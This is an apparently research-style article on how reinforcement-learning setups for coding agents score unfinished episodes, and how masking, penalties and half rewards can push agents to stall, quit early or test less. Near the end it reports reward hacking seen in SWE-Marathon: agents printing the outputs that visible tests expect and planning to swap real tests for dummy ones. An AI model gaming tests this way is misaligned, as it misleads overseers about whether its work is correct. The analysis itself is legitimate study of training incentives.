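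Liu and colleagues say the −1 reward has almost no effect in their main run, which has no length penalty. It can still matter in a group where every episode fails. If seven of eight episodes are well-formed failures that score 0 and one is malformed and scores −1, the average is −0.125. Each of the seven then gets an advantage of +0.125, so training reinforces failed attempts. This should be rare if malformed endings are rare. On a sample of R2E-Gym tasks that the 4B model had already mastered, 3 of 1,200 episodes ended in a format error or an overlong reply.

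In evaluation, submission is optional, and the tests run on the files as the agent left them. A model that fixed every bug but never submitted would therefore score zero in training and 100% on the benchmark. *TreeFlex* (2026), which studies agents that navigate their own search trees, uses both rules in one comparison. Its own agent earns 0 unless it calls a finish tool, while FoldAgent, an earlier system run with its released prompt, is graded on its final files whether or not it submits.

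An agent can learn to submit from zero scoring only if some of its episodes already end in a submission. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first ran Qwen3.5-4B in the R2E-Gym harness, which has a separate finish action. About 96% of episodes reached the turn limit, often without a submission. If episodes were independent, all eight in a group would reach the limit 72% of the time (0.96⁸). Under zero scoring, those groups would provide no training signal because every episode would get the same reward.

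Kim and colleagues replaced the harness with a simpler one that has five tools and no finish action. Any reply without a tool call ends the episode, and the tests run on the resulting repository. Without any training, the model's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. The tools and instructions changed too, so the new ending rule explains only part of the gain. A much larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 66.5% with either harness.

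If submission is defined more loosely, a formatting mistake can count as submitting. In two of the four public training frameworks that Liu and colleagues tested, a turn with no readable tool call ends the episode, and the framework grades the repository as it stands.

### A penalty for every turn past the tenth

Golubev and colleagues also charge for turns before the cap. They adapted a penalty from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that penalises overlong replies by token count, and counted turns instead. If R is 1 for a correct patch and 0 otherwise, an episode of T turns gets

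- R, if T < L
- R − (T − L) / (T_max − L), if T ≥ L

where L is the threshold at which the penalty starts and T_max is the turn cap. They set L to 10 and trained with a cap of 40 turns, then with a cap of 80.

| Episode ends on turn | Success, cap 40 | Failure, cap 40 | Success, cap 80 | Failure, cap 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 40 | 0 | −1 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
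| 80 | – | – | 0 | −1 |

A correct patch on the last permitted turn receives no more reward than a wrong one on turn 10. After turn 10, each turn reduces the reward for a correct patch by 1/30 under a cap of 40 turns and by 1/70 under a cap of 80. Spending three turns on running the tests and fixing what they reveal therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points under the cap of 40, or by more than about 4 points under the cap of 80.

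The penalty can reverse the decision about whether to set up a test environment. In the earlier example, with a cap of 40 and no penalty, 12 turns of setup raise the chance of success from 0.5 for an unchecked fix to 0.94. With the penalty, the average reward is 0.46 with setup and still 0.5 for the unchecked fix, so the agent should skip the setup. With the penalty and a cap of 80, the average reward with setup is 0.79, so the agent should do it. Raising the cap here both gives the agent more turns and reduces the penalty for each one.

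The penalty also applies to failures, which creates an incentive to give up. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard task fail under the cap of 40 turns, four on turn 10 and four at the cap. The quick failures score 0 and the others score −1, so the average is −0.5 and the quick failures get an advantage of +0.5 (before Golubev and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation). If every failure scored zero, this group would provide no learning signal. With the penalty, training makes a quick wrong submission more likely. Kim and colleagues avoid this by penalising length only in completed, successful episodes.

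The agents in Golubev and colleagues' second stage took more turns and submitted more often. Their model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 20.5% on SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning, 35.7% after the first stage and 39.0% after the second. But the second stage also doubled the context and used harder tasks, and there is no matching run without the penalty. An agent can therefore improve under this rule, but it is unclear whether the penalty helped.

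A fixed penalty for not finishing is simpler. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely and scores them against a rubric, gives −0.5 to any episode that hits the token limit before it finishes, on the grounds that an incomplete attempt can't be scored reliably. In a coding task with pass-or-fail tests, the same rule would give the agent an incentive to submit even a patch that was certain to fail, because the submission would earn 0 instead of −0.5.

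### Grading the work at the cut-off

Song and colleagues initially gave unfinished episodes zero reward. Early in training, their agent sometimes got stuck writing, running and rewriting tests without ever submitting. About 20% of episodes ran out of turns or tokens. The average reward declined and training eventually collapsed.

Song and colleagues then ran the hidden tests on the patches from those episodes and found that 24.3% of the unfinished episodes had already solved the issue. Together, the two figures imply that about one in twenty of all episodes contained a correct patch that earned no reward. They blame the agent's underconfidence, which kept it rechecking its work, and its own tests, which were stricter than the task required.

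Song and colleagues' remedy was forced submission. When an episode reaches its turn, token or time limit, the system grades the current state of the repository as if the agent had submitted it. A correct patch then earns 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one earns 0. If an episode fails because a container didn't start, they mask it, meaning that they leave it out of the update, because the agent didn't cause the failure.

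The change matters most when correct patches are scarce. Song and colleagues sample only four episodes per task. If one episode produces a correct patch but doesn't submit it, and the other three fail, the model learns nothing from the group under zero scoring. Forced submission gives the unfinished episode an advantage of +0.5 under their version of the formula.

With forced submission, the reward rose steadily from 0.35, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified went from 57.8% before reinforcement learning to 61.4%. The published comparison is with masking rather than zero scoring, so it supports the new rule as part of a working recipe but doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.

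Song and colleagues also hoped that half reward would discourage redundant work, but the agent tended to submit later after reinforcement learning than before it. Under an evaluation cap of 150 turns, the trained agent's episodes clustered at 120 to 140 turns. It spent many of the extra turns running commands and editing code, and some of that work was probably useful, since the solve rate rose.

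Kim and colleagues also give a reward of 0.5 for a correct patch in an episode that reaches a limit, but their agent reached the limit less often after training. In a harness it hadn't trained in, with a cap of 150 turns, it reached the cap in 9.8% of episodes, compared with 31.6% for the original model. They added a length penalty from the third of five training rounds, so the half reward may not be the reason for the drop.

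### One group of eight under four rules

Suppose eight episodes attempt the same task. Three submit a correct patch, three submit a wrong one and two reach the turn cap. One of the two unfinished episodes has a correct patch in its repository. The table gives the advantage of each kind of episode, not divided by the standard deviation.

| | Zero if unfinished | −0.5 if unfinished | Half reward if correct | Full reward if correct |
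|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| Submitted, correct (3) | +0.625 | +0.75 | +0.5625 | +0.5 |
| Submitted, wrong (3) | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.4375 | −0.5 |
| Unfinished, correct (1) | −0.375 | −0.75 | +0.0625 | +0.5 |
| Unfinished, wrong (1) | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.4375 | −0.5 |
| Gain from submitting on the last turn | p | p + 0.5 | p/2 | 0 |

If unfinished episodes score zero, training discourages the correct patch from the unfinished episode exactly as much as a wrong submission. If they get half reward, the patch gets a small positive advantage, because 0.5 is above the group's average of 0.4375.

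On an easier task, half reward has the opposite effect. If four episodes had submitted a correct patch and two a wrong one, the average reward would be 0.5625 and the unfinished correct patch would get an advantage of −0.0625. Training would then make the actions behind it less likely, although much less strongly than the actions behind a wrong patch, which would get −0.5625.

There is a simple condition for when this happens. Let k be the number of correct submissions, m the number of correct but unfinished episodes and f the number of episodes with a wrong patch. Half reward has a positive advantage when

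(k + 0.5m) / (k + m + f) < 0.5

which simplifies to k < f. So half reward reinforces late correct work only when wrong patches outnumber correct submissions. The same condition holds for Song and colleagues' version of the formula, which changes only the size of the advantages.

This seems sensible. A late but correct patch is valuable on a task the agent usually fails, but on a task it usually solves in time, the late episode is a worse example than the others. As the agent improves, it solves more tasks in time, so half reward increasingly trains it to finish.

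The last row of the table gives the average gain from submitting a patch with probability p of passing, compared with letting the episode run out. If unfinished work earns full reward, the agent has no reason to submit. With half reward, it gains little by submitting a doubtful patch, only 0.05 when p is 0.1.

Under half reward, it is sometimes also better to edit on the last turn than to submit. Suppose an agent with one turn left has a patch with a 30% chance of passing, and it has just found a mistake whose correction would raise that to 80%. Submitting the current patch earns 0.3 on average, while correcting it and letting the episode run out earns 0.4. Under zero scoring, the correction would earn nothing. A last-turn edit is worthwhile under half reward if it more than doubles the chance of passing.

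### Patches the agent did not know were right

Together AI objects to rewarding unfinished episodes. An agent may stumble on a correct patch without realising it, and rewarding the episode then reinforces everything else the agent did. In Together AI's example, an agent has the right answer within 10 steps and then patches random files. If such habits build up over many updates, training can collapse. When only deliberate submissions earn reward, the agent has a reason to test its work until it is confident enough to submit.

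The objection is strongest against full reward. In the group above, full reward would give every turn of the unfinished correct episode, including the random edits, the same +0.5 as the turns of a correct submission. Half reward reduces this to +0.0625. Zero reward gives every turn −0.375, which discourages the pointless edits but also the turns that fixed the bug. A single score for the whole episode can't reward the fix and also discourage the edits that came after it.

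The agents in Song and colleagues' runs may not have been "underconfident" when they hesitated to submit. Of the unfinished episodes, 24.3% held a correct patch. If the starting reward of 0.35 comes from the same stage of training, roughly 41% to 44% of submitted patches were correct, so an unfinished episode was a sign that the patch was less likely to work. The agents should still have submitted, because a wrong patch carried no penalty under zero scoring. Their failure to do so shows that they hadn't learned the scoring rule, but not that they had misjudged their patches.

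Requiring a submission doesn't ensure that the agent understood the problem. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 training tasks and found that in 5,351 of them, the tests accepted a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue description alone. An agent can submit such a patch deliberately and get full reward.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with zero reward for unfinished episodes and reported 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Kim and colleagues trained the same model with half reward and reported 61.5%. The first recipe needed about a sixth as many training episodes, but the two also differ in their tasks, harness and training algorithm, so the final scores don't show which scoring rule is better.

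Together AI masks unfinished episodes, so training neither reinforces nor discourages a correct patch that the agent never submitted.

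## Leaving unfinished episodes out of training, and the incentive to stall

Masking began with models that answer in a single long reply. A reply that reaches its length limit stops before the answer and scores as a failure, even if everything up to that point was sound. DAPO, the GRPO variant with the length penalty, can also leave such replies out of the update, which is called overlong filtering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which uses a switch f_i that is 1 if reply i contains the marker that ends a finished reply and 0 if it doesn't:

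loss = − [Σ_i f_i · Σ_t ℓ(i, t)] / [Σ_i f_i · |o_i|]

Here ℓ(i, t) is the usual training term for token t of reply i, including the advantage, and |o_i| is the reply's length in tokens. A masked reply drops out of both sums, so the finished replies determine the whole update.

Whether leaving out unfinished episodes helps depends on the limit, because a tight limit often stops good work while a generous one mostly stops replies that were making no progress. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which tests training techniques on reasoning problems, found a substantial benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 20,000, filtering out unfinished replies mostly removed ones the model could learn little from, and the models wrote longer replies than they did without the filter.

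### Compact filtering in DeepSWE

An agent's episode can run out of turns or time as well as tokens, so Together AI extended the rule for DeepSWE in July 2025. Its version, compact filtering, masks any episode that fills the context, reaches the turn cap or exceeds a 20-minute time limit. Training with this rule for 200 updates raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%.

Together AI gives two reasons for the filter. First, it objects to rewarding patches that the agent didn't know were right. Second, it trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the filter and reports that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Scoring unfinished episodes zero would avoid rewarding those patches too, but masking the episodes also keeps their turns from getting a negative advantage.

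The other reason is that the filter spreads the agent's reasoning over more turns. During training, the average reply got shorter while the average number of turns rose. The agent learned to use about 2,000 tokens on a turn when locating a bug and only 100 to 200 on routine steps. It also began to find and run the repository's existing tests. These trends come from a run with the filter on, which doesn't show that the filter caused them. Stalling would also raise the number of turns, although the rising benchmark score suggests that many of the extra turns were useful.

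### Masked episodes that still count in the average

A masked episode can still affect the other episodes in its group. In ScienceIDE, Geng and colleagues mask episodes that reach the 50-turn cap or the token limit but include their scores in the group's average. They argue that a cut-off is not evidence that the earlier tokens were bad, but that the episode's score is still useful for judging the rest of the group.

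Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, do the same with agents that answer questions by searching the web. Their agents have at most 8 turns, and 10% to 15% of episodes run out of turns or tokens. These episodes count as −0.2 in the average of their group of 16 but have no direct effect on the update. Episodes with a malformed tool call also score −0.2, but the system trains on them. When the researchers let agents continue after malformed calls, a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 40 updates into producing little except malformed calls.

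The alternative is to remove unfinished episodes from the average as well. The difference shows up in the earlier group of eight, where three episodes submit a correct patch, three submit a wrong one and two reach the cap:

| | Zero, not masked | Masked, counted as 0 | Masked, counted as −0.2 | Removed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| Submitted, correct (3) | +0.625 | +0.625 | +0.675 | +0.5 |
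| Submitted, wrong (3) | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.325 | −0.5 |
| Unfinished (2) | −0.375 | No update | No update | No update |
| Total for the six submissions | +0.75 | +0.75 | +1.05 | 0 |

All six finished episodes include a submission, so a positive total makes submitting more likely overall. Counting unfinished episodes in the average encourages finishing, even though training never penalises running out of turns. Removing them entirely eliminates this effect.

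### Why masking can favour running on

The incentive for a single episode follows from the advantage formula. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let p be the chance that the agent's current patch passes, and m the group's average reward. Submitting the patch has an expected advantage of

p − m

(If m is the average of the other seven episodes, the exact value is 7/8 of this, with the same sign.)

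Let p be the expected score from submitting and m the group's average score. If unfinished episodes score zero and stay in training, hitting the cap has an advantage of −m. Submitting is then better by p, which is never negative. If unfinished episodes are masked, hitting the cap has an advantage of 0, so submitting is better only when p is greater than m. Masking an unfinished episode therefore has the same effect as giving it the group's average score.

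If the other attempts at a task succeed three times out of four, submitting a patch with a 40% chance of passing has an expected advantage of −0.35, so under masking the agent does better to let the turns run out. If every other attempt has failed, submitting the same patch has an expected advantage of +0.4. Masking therefore discourages doubtful submissions most on tasks that the agent usually solves. Removing unfinished episodes from the average makes this worse because it raises the average. In the group of eight, a patch would need a 50% chance of passing to be worth submitting, compared with 37.5% if unfinished episodes count as zero.

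An agent doesn't know m and doesn't need to. If submissions made after a failed test tend to do worse than the group's average, training makes the agent less likely to submit after a failed test. It may instead fix the fault and raise p above m, which is the careful testing that Together AI wanted to encourage. But if it can't improve the patch, it may stall by rerunning the same test until it reaches the cap. Masking removes the penalty for reaching the cap in both cases.

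Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-o3*, train a model to search long videos for evidence and mask episodes that run out of turns. To encourage the model to finish, they give correct answers a bonus that shrinks with every tool call beyond a reference number. The bonus favours quick correct answers over slow ones, but it doesn't penalise an unsure agent for searching until the cap, because they mask that episode.

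### Measured changes in episode length

The most direct way to test for stalling is to train with and without the mask and compare how many episodes reach a limit. Geng and colleagues report one run of each kind:

| | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.339, rising to 0.573, then 0.078 | 0.487 → 0.914 |
| Episodes that reached a limit | 29% → 39% | 28.9% → 2.3% |
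| Turns per episode | 34.9 → 49.5 | 32.2 → 24.1 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 → 327 | 1,095 → 1,165 |

The agent penalised for running out of turns ended up using nearly all 50 in the average episode, while the agent trained with unfinished episodes masked out learned to finish in about half that many. This is the opposite of what we would expect if masking simply encouraged agents to stall.

Geng and colleagues blame the way the penalty spreads over tokens. Their loss averages over all tokens in the batch, so long episodes carry the most weight. If the six submitted episodes in a group of eight took 25 turns each and the two unfinished ones took 60, the unfinished ones would hold 44% of the group's turns, and all of those turns would get a negative advantage. In the run without the mask, the agent responded by writing less on each turn. It then made less progress per turn, so it reached the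 turn cap more often and was penalised more. Even when the reward favours submission, training may first change some other behaviour, such as how much the agent writes per turn.

The mask's effect on finishing fits the table of advantages, because these unfinished episodes still counted in the average. Early in training on LAPS, a plasma simulation code, finished episodes had an average reward of 0.683, compared with 0.427 for all episodes, so finished episodes usually had a positive advantage. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to 0.055 because few episodes still reached a limit. On the second code, an ocean model, the share of episodes that reached a limit fell less, from 34.1% to 23.8%.

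The tasks in these runs were unusually easy to finish because the instructions gave the file, the line and the kind of edit needed, which left the agent little to search for. The two runs also started from different average rewards, and a single run of each kind can't show how much of the difference in their results was chance. Rewards did rise on tasks held out from training, from 0.357 to 0.857 on LAPS and from 0.286 to 0.571 on the ocean model.

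There is clearer evidence of models writing longer replies in coding tasks that take a single reply. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared no masking, full masking and several partial rates on programming problems. The more replies were masked, the faster replies grew and the closer their length settled to the limit. Masking 30% of the replies that reached the limit made replies grow about as fast as masking all of them. The replies also became less varied. With full masking, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply.

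Li and colleagues also included masked replies in the group's average, and replies still grew longer, so counting them doesn't always prevent lengthening. Longer replies can be useful, since harder programming problems need more reasoning. But accuracy fell under full masking, which suggests that the extra length had stopped helping by then.

### The disagreement between DeepSWE and SWE-Master

Song and colleagues tried DeepSWE's rule in SWE-Master and got the opposite result. They scored unfinished episodes zero and masked them, and the reward declined steadily until training collapsed. The reward rose under their own rule, which forces a submission and gives it half reward.

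Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. DeepSWE used only reinforcement learning, on the relatively simple R2E-Gym tasks. SWE-Master had first learned from about 60,000 examples produced by stronger models, and it trained on a harder mix of tasks. Neither team varied the starting model or the tasks separately, so this explanation is untested.

In SWE-Master, 24.3% of unfinished patches were correct, and the starting reward was 0.35. If those figures applied within each group, the stalling derivation implies that submitting such a patch would have had an expected advantage of about −0.11. Under masking, training would then have discouraged the agent from submitting in the situations where it was already failing to submit.

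This is suggestive but far from proof. Unfinished episodes probably cluster on hard tasks, where the group's average is lower too, so the gap within a group could be smaller or reversed. Testing the explanation would require comparing the unfinished patches with the other attempts at the same task. The collapse in reward that Song and colleagues describe could also have other causes.

### When masking removes too much

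Masking can also fail by leaving too little data. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which a large share of replies were long for good reason and regularly reached the limit. Masking, which many guides recommend, discarded most of the batch. Each group had too few replies left to differ in reward, so the advantages went to zero and the reward stopped improving, and the cause wasn't visible in the loss.

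The mask had hidden that the length limit was too low, so Verma raised the limit to let good replies finish. Verma advises masking only when replies rarely reach the limit, and checking what fraction of each batch the mask removes.

Small groups are more likely to run short of finished episodes. If half of all episodes reach a limit, independently of one another, about 31% of groups of four have at most one finished episode, compared with about 4% of groups of eight. SWE-Master used groups of four and DeepSWE used groups of eight. At the 20% rate that Song and colleagues saw early in training, only about 3% of groups of four would have at most one finished episode, so lack of data probably didn't start their collapse. It could have made the collapse worse if more episodes reached the limit later.

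Counting masked episodes in the average reduces this problem too. Suppose one episode in a group of eight submits a correct patch and the other seven run out of turns. If those seven count as zero reward in the average, the successful episode has an advantage of +0.875, but if they are removed, it is compared only with itself, so its advantage is zero.

Li and colleagues limit the damage by masking selectively. Their conditional mask applies only when all of the following hold:

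- The reply has reached the maximum length.
- The grader has not marked it as incorrect, so it is either correct or incomplete.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
- A random draw selects it for masking.

A reply stuck in a loop therefore keeps its ordinary advantage, so training can discourage it. This version was more stable than either no masking or full masking and reached a higher final accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 38.7%, compared with 36.3% for a version of DAPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 24.0%, compared with 20.4%. The method also sets the sampling temperature differently, so the mask may account for only part of those gains.

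A coding agent would need a different way to detect loops. Other tokens come between two identical test runs, and rerunning a test makes sense after an edit but not if nothing has changed.

### Penalising idling and loops directly

Another approach is to penalise the unwanted behaviour itself. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, train a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 turns. Another language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1, and the system subtracts 0.10 for each of four behaviours:

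- **Idling:** the agent fails after fewer than three tool calls.
- **Using up a turn's token allowance:** the agent reaches the limit on one turn without calling a tool or giving a correct answer. This is separate from the cap on turns.
- **Looping:** the agent fails and has repeated stock phrases that indicate stalled reasoning.
- **Repeating searches:** the agent repeats a query or makes one that is nearly the same. This applies even if the answer is correct.

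The penalties cover both giving up early and wasting turns, but they can't lower the reward below zero. If the agent repeats its searches, a partly correct answer worth 0.4 falls to 0.3, while a completely wrong answer stays at 0. An agent that quits after two searches with a wrong answer therefore gets the same reward as one that loops for 75 turns and is wrong. In a coding task with pass-or-fail tests, the first three penalties would never have any effect, because they apply only to failures, which already score 0.

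Tai and colleagues report no run without the penalties, so it isn't clear what effect the penalties had. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five updates to 21.7 in the last five, while the cap went from 25 turns to 75, so the agent didn't expand its work to fill the new limit. Throughout training, wrong answers took more tool calls on average than correct ones, but harder questions would produce that pattern even without stalling.

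In one published training episode, the agent used all 75 turns on a question about how many red life rings hung beside a hotel pool in a photograph. It made 35 text searches and 21 image searches, many of them rewordings of the same description, and also looked for the benchmark's answers online. It eventually gave the right number. The penalty for near-identical queries evidently hadn't stopped the agent from rewording them, and a full reward for the final answer would have reinforced the reworded searches along with the useful ones.

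### Which cut-offs to mask

Masking is easiest to justify when the agent didn't cause the cut-off, such as when a busy server makes an episode time out. A zero score would penalise turns that might have led to a correct patch, and the agent can't learn to prevent the delay.

For turn caps, which the agent can avoid by submitting, masking makes most sense when few episodes run out of turns and those that do are still making progress. Counting the masked episodes in the group's average preserves some pressure to finish. If many productive episodes run out of turns, it is better to raise the cap, as in Verma's case. If the agent already has a patch and keeps rechecking it, zero scoring or forced submission is better, because masking removes the direct pressure to submit.

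Developers can check whether masking encourages stalling by running the hidden tests on unfinished patches and comparing the pass rate with the group's average on the same tasks. If the unfinished patches pass at least as often, training favours submitting them even with masking. If they pass less often, masking favours running on to the cap, and a rising share of episodes that reach it is a warning that the agent is learning to stall.

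## Early submission and skipped checks

An agent that edits a file and submits without running a test may judge that the work is done, or it may have too few turns left to act on a failed test. It may also have stopped testing during training because testing never earned a reward. The transcript can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Raising the turn cap helps an agent that is short of turns but does little in the other two cases.

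### What one more test is worth

Suppose the agent has a patch that passes the hidden tests with probability p. Running a test exposes a wrong patch with probability d, and the agent then repairs it in time with probability r. Tests can also mislead. With probability f, the test fails on a correct patch, and the agent then breaks the patch with probability b. The test changes the chance of success by

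(1 − p) · d · r − p · f · b

If p = 0.4, d = 0.5, r = 0.4, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the test raises the chance of success by about 11 percentage points. If training improves the agent's patches so that p is 0.7, the same test adds only about 4 points, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. Testing less as the agent improves may therefore be sensible, provided the agent judges its own patches correctly.

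The turn cap affects r. With one or two turns left, the agent can't repair anything, so r is 0 and running the test can only do harm. The test also uses a turn that the agent may need to submit its work.

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a test is rewarded only through this change in the chance of success. If the agent writes weak tests, d is small. If it can't fix the faults they reveal, r is small however many turns remain. In both cases the gain is close to zero, so training does little to preserve the habit of testing. Even a gain of 4 percentage points is hard for GRPO to pick up, because it adds only 40 successes per 1,000 episodes and the algorithm spreads each episode's score over every token.

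### Test runs fell by almost half

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (October 2026) reports the clearest measured decline in test runs. The paper describes a method called HarnessAdapt-RL, which adapts the harness during training. Its experiments trained the model Qwen3.5-9B for two epochs on 1,058 repair tasks with a cap of 60 turns. The table gives the average number of test runs per episode in the first ten updates of each epoch.

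| Training setup | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, basic harness | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| Written hints, basic harness | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
| Written hints, testing tool and reminders | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

A second model wrote the hints, which described when a kind of repair applies but contained no code. In the last setup, the harness also had a tool for running a focused check. When the agent prepared its patch, the harness warned it if it hadn't run a check since its latest edit. Testing fell most in this setup, so the tool and the warning weren't enough to keep the agent testing.

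The 57% figure is harder to interpret than the 45%. Tang and colleagues were still adding the tools and reminders during the first five updates of epoch 1, so the starting count combines results from several harnesses. They also gave hints on all tasks in epoch 1 but on only 512 in epoch 2. Neither change affects the plain GRPO run.

A shortage of turns could explain part of the decline in testing. The average episode under plain GRPO took 52 of its 60 turns, and agents may have learned over the first epoch that testing late left too few turns to submit. But successful episodes averaged about 24,600 tokens, compared with 32,200 for all episodes. If turns scale with tokens, a typical success took about 40 turns and had 20 left. Episodes with hints averaged only 48 turns, yet testing fell by almost the same proportion as under plain GRPO.

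Better patches could also explain part of the decline in testing. Plain GRPO raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.2% to 47.8%, even though the agent tested less during training. It might have improved further if it had kept testing.

Tang and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. They ran each setup once and say that the counts are descriptive and don't establish a cause. Three runs fell by similar amounts, which makes a fluke less likely, but all three used the same model, tasks and cap.

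### A patch tool that runs the tests

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that redesigned the harness during training, read transcripts from the second epoch and found that the agent was testing less. To fix this, it changed the tool that writes the agent's edits to a patch file. After writing the patch, the tool now looks for existing tests related to the change. A test file gets three points for a matching filename, two for mentioning a function or class that the patch changes, and one for a matching directory. The tool then runs up to two of the highest-scoring files within 25 seconds.

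The harness reports any failures and reminds the agent to inspect them before submitting. It doesn't block the submission, and the agent can still run other tests.

Agents in this harness normally prepare a patch anyway, so the automatic tests take no extra turn. The tests also run whether or not the agent would have chosen to test. The change should therefore help regardless of what caused the decline, so its success isn't evidence for any particular cause.

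To decide whether to keep the change, the system ran 184 episodes each with the new and old harnesses, on the same tasks. The pass rate was 6.3% higher in relative terms with the new harness. If about half the episodes passed, that is a gap of about 3 percentage points, which could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. The acceptance rule requires only that the pass rate or the share of episodes usable for training goes up and that neither goes down.

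The final, larger evaluation compared two runs that started from the same model at the end of epoch 1, one with the old harness and one with continued revisions to it. The run with revisions scored 2.6 percentage points higher across 1,442 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.3 points. The interval covers variation between tasks but not between training runs. Besides automatic testing, the revisions included a tool for undoing edits and a reminder to prefer focused tests to repeated runs of the whole suite, so automatic testing may account for only part of the gain.

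GPT-5.6 Sol later proposed asking the agent to run another test itself whenever the tool found no relevant tests. The pass rate fell by 2.3% in relative terms, and the system rejected the proposal. The extra test may have lowered the pass rate by using up turns, but the difference is too small to be sure.

### Long tasks with a hidden deadline

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, studied how agents fail when they have hours to work. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. Each attempt had a time limit of 2 to 10 hours, which the agents weren't told. GPT-5.5 then read the transcripts of failed attempts on ten of the projects. Excluding crashes and unclear cases left 526 failures.

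| Category | Share | What happened | Can the clock explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | 41.6% | The submitted code didn't build or did the wrong thing | Not directly |
| Timeout | 31.4% | Time ran out before a clean submission | Yes, though some agents were stuck |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% | The agent tried to fool the grader | Not directly |
| Premature termination | 7.6% | The agent chose to stop with work unfinished | Not as a response to a known deadline |
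| Poor self-verification | 4.0% | The agent's own tests missed the fault | Not directly |

The time limit directly explains only the timeouts, and some of those came from reasoning loops or hung programs rather than steady work that needed more hours. An agent that doesn't know its deadline can't cut back on checks to meet it. It could still have a general habit of stopping early, perhaps from training under a cap, but these evaluations can't show where a habit came from.

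In one of the voluntary stops, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted the C compiler near the end of its allotted time, with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. It knew that two were failing, and it scored zero because every test had to pass. The agent didn't know the time limit, so the timing was probably a coincidence and not a response to time pressure. It may have judged the result good enough, or doubted that it could fix the last two.

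In another attempt at the compiler, GPT-5.5 worked for about 513 steps, then stopped implementing the remaining language features and instead wrote code that printed the outputs the visible tests expected. The grader detected this and gave it zero. Agents also turned to cheating very early. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to rewrite the Kubernetes server-management system in Rust, decided after about 25 steps that doing the task honestly was infeasible. It then planned to replace the real tests with 3,005 dummy ones. That early in the run, difficulty is a much better explanation than fatigue or a shortage of time.

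Other agents tested a lot and were still wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its own test loop for a WebAssembly interpreter, which reported 34,212 passes and no failures. The official suite included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected, but the agent's loop silently accepted them. In the formula, d was low for exactly the faults that remained. More turns would have helped only if the agent had used them to write different tests.

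The shares depend on how Desai and colleagues assign categories. Each failure gets only one main label, and evidence of cheating overrides everything else. Poor self-verification is the main label for 4.0% of failures, but 524 of the 526 had some weakness in testing. Because nearly every failure had such a weakness, it is hard to tell which ones better testing would have prevented. GPT-5.5 did all the labelling, and nobody measured how often another model would agree.

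The harness, the software around the model, can also affect how a model ends its work. Reward hacking made up 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in OpenAI's Codex harness and 57% in Terminus 2, an open-source harness.

### Training that increased exploration and checking

Agents took more turns after training in both DeepSWE and SWE-Master, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues reported. The DeepSWE agent also began to run existing tests. A rising turn count is weak evidence of more testing, since an agent can use the extra turns for edits, searches or pointless repetition.

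In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) removed working features from open-source projects and trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 to rebuild them, using 5,545 tasks and a cap of 500 turns. They measured exploration as the number of distinct reads and searches before the agent's first edit, and checking as the number of distinct test commands, small test programs and similar checks after its last edit. The table compares early and late training, with training episodes in the first row and benchmarks outside the training set in the others.

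| Tasks | Exploration | Checks after the last edit | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 27.2 → 40.1 | 2.03 → 2.53 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (repository repair) | 23.1 → 35.5 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (whole programs) | 55.7 → 83.6 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks in a shell) | 11.9 → 16.8 | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward doesn't always reduce checking, and it can make an agent read more before it starts to edit. On ProgramBench, the agent took 32 fewer turns but explored more and still checked about as much, so shorter episodes don't necessarily mean less preparation.

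The cap was far looser here. The average SWE-bench Pro episode ended after about 50 turns, a tenth of the 500 allowed in training, whereas Tang and colleagues' agents used 87% of their allowed turns. Time pressure would produce this pattern. But the two projects also differ in model, tasks, harness and how they count checks. Tang and colleagues count every test run, while Ye and colleagues count a repeated command once and ignore everything before the final edit. An agent that stopped rerunning the same test after each small change could score worse on the first measure and the same on the second.

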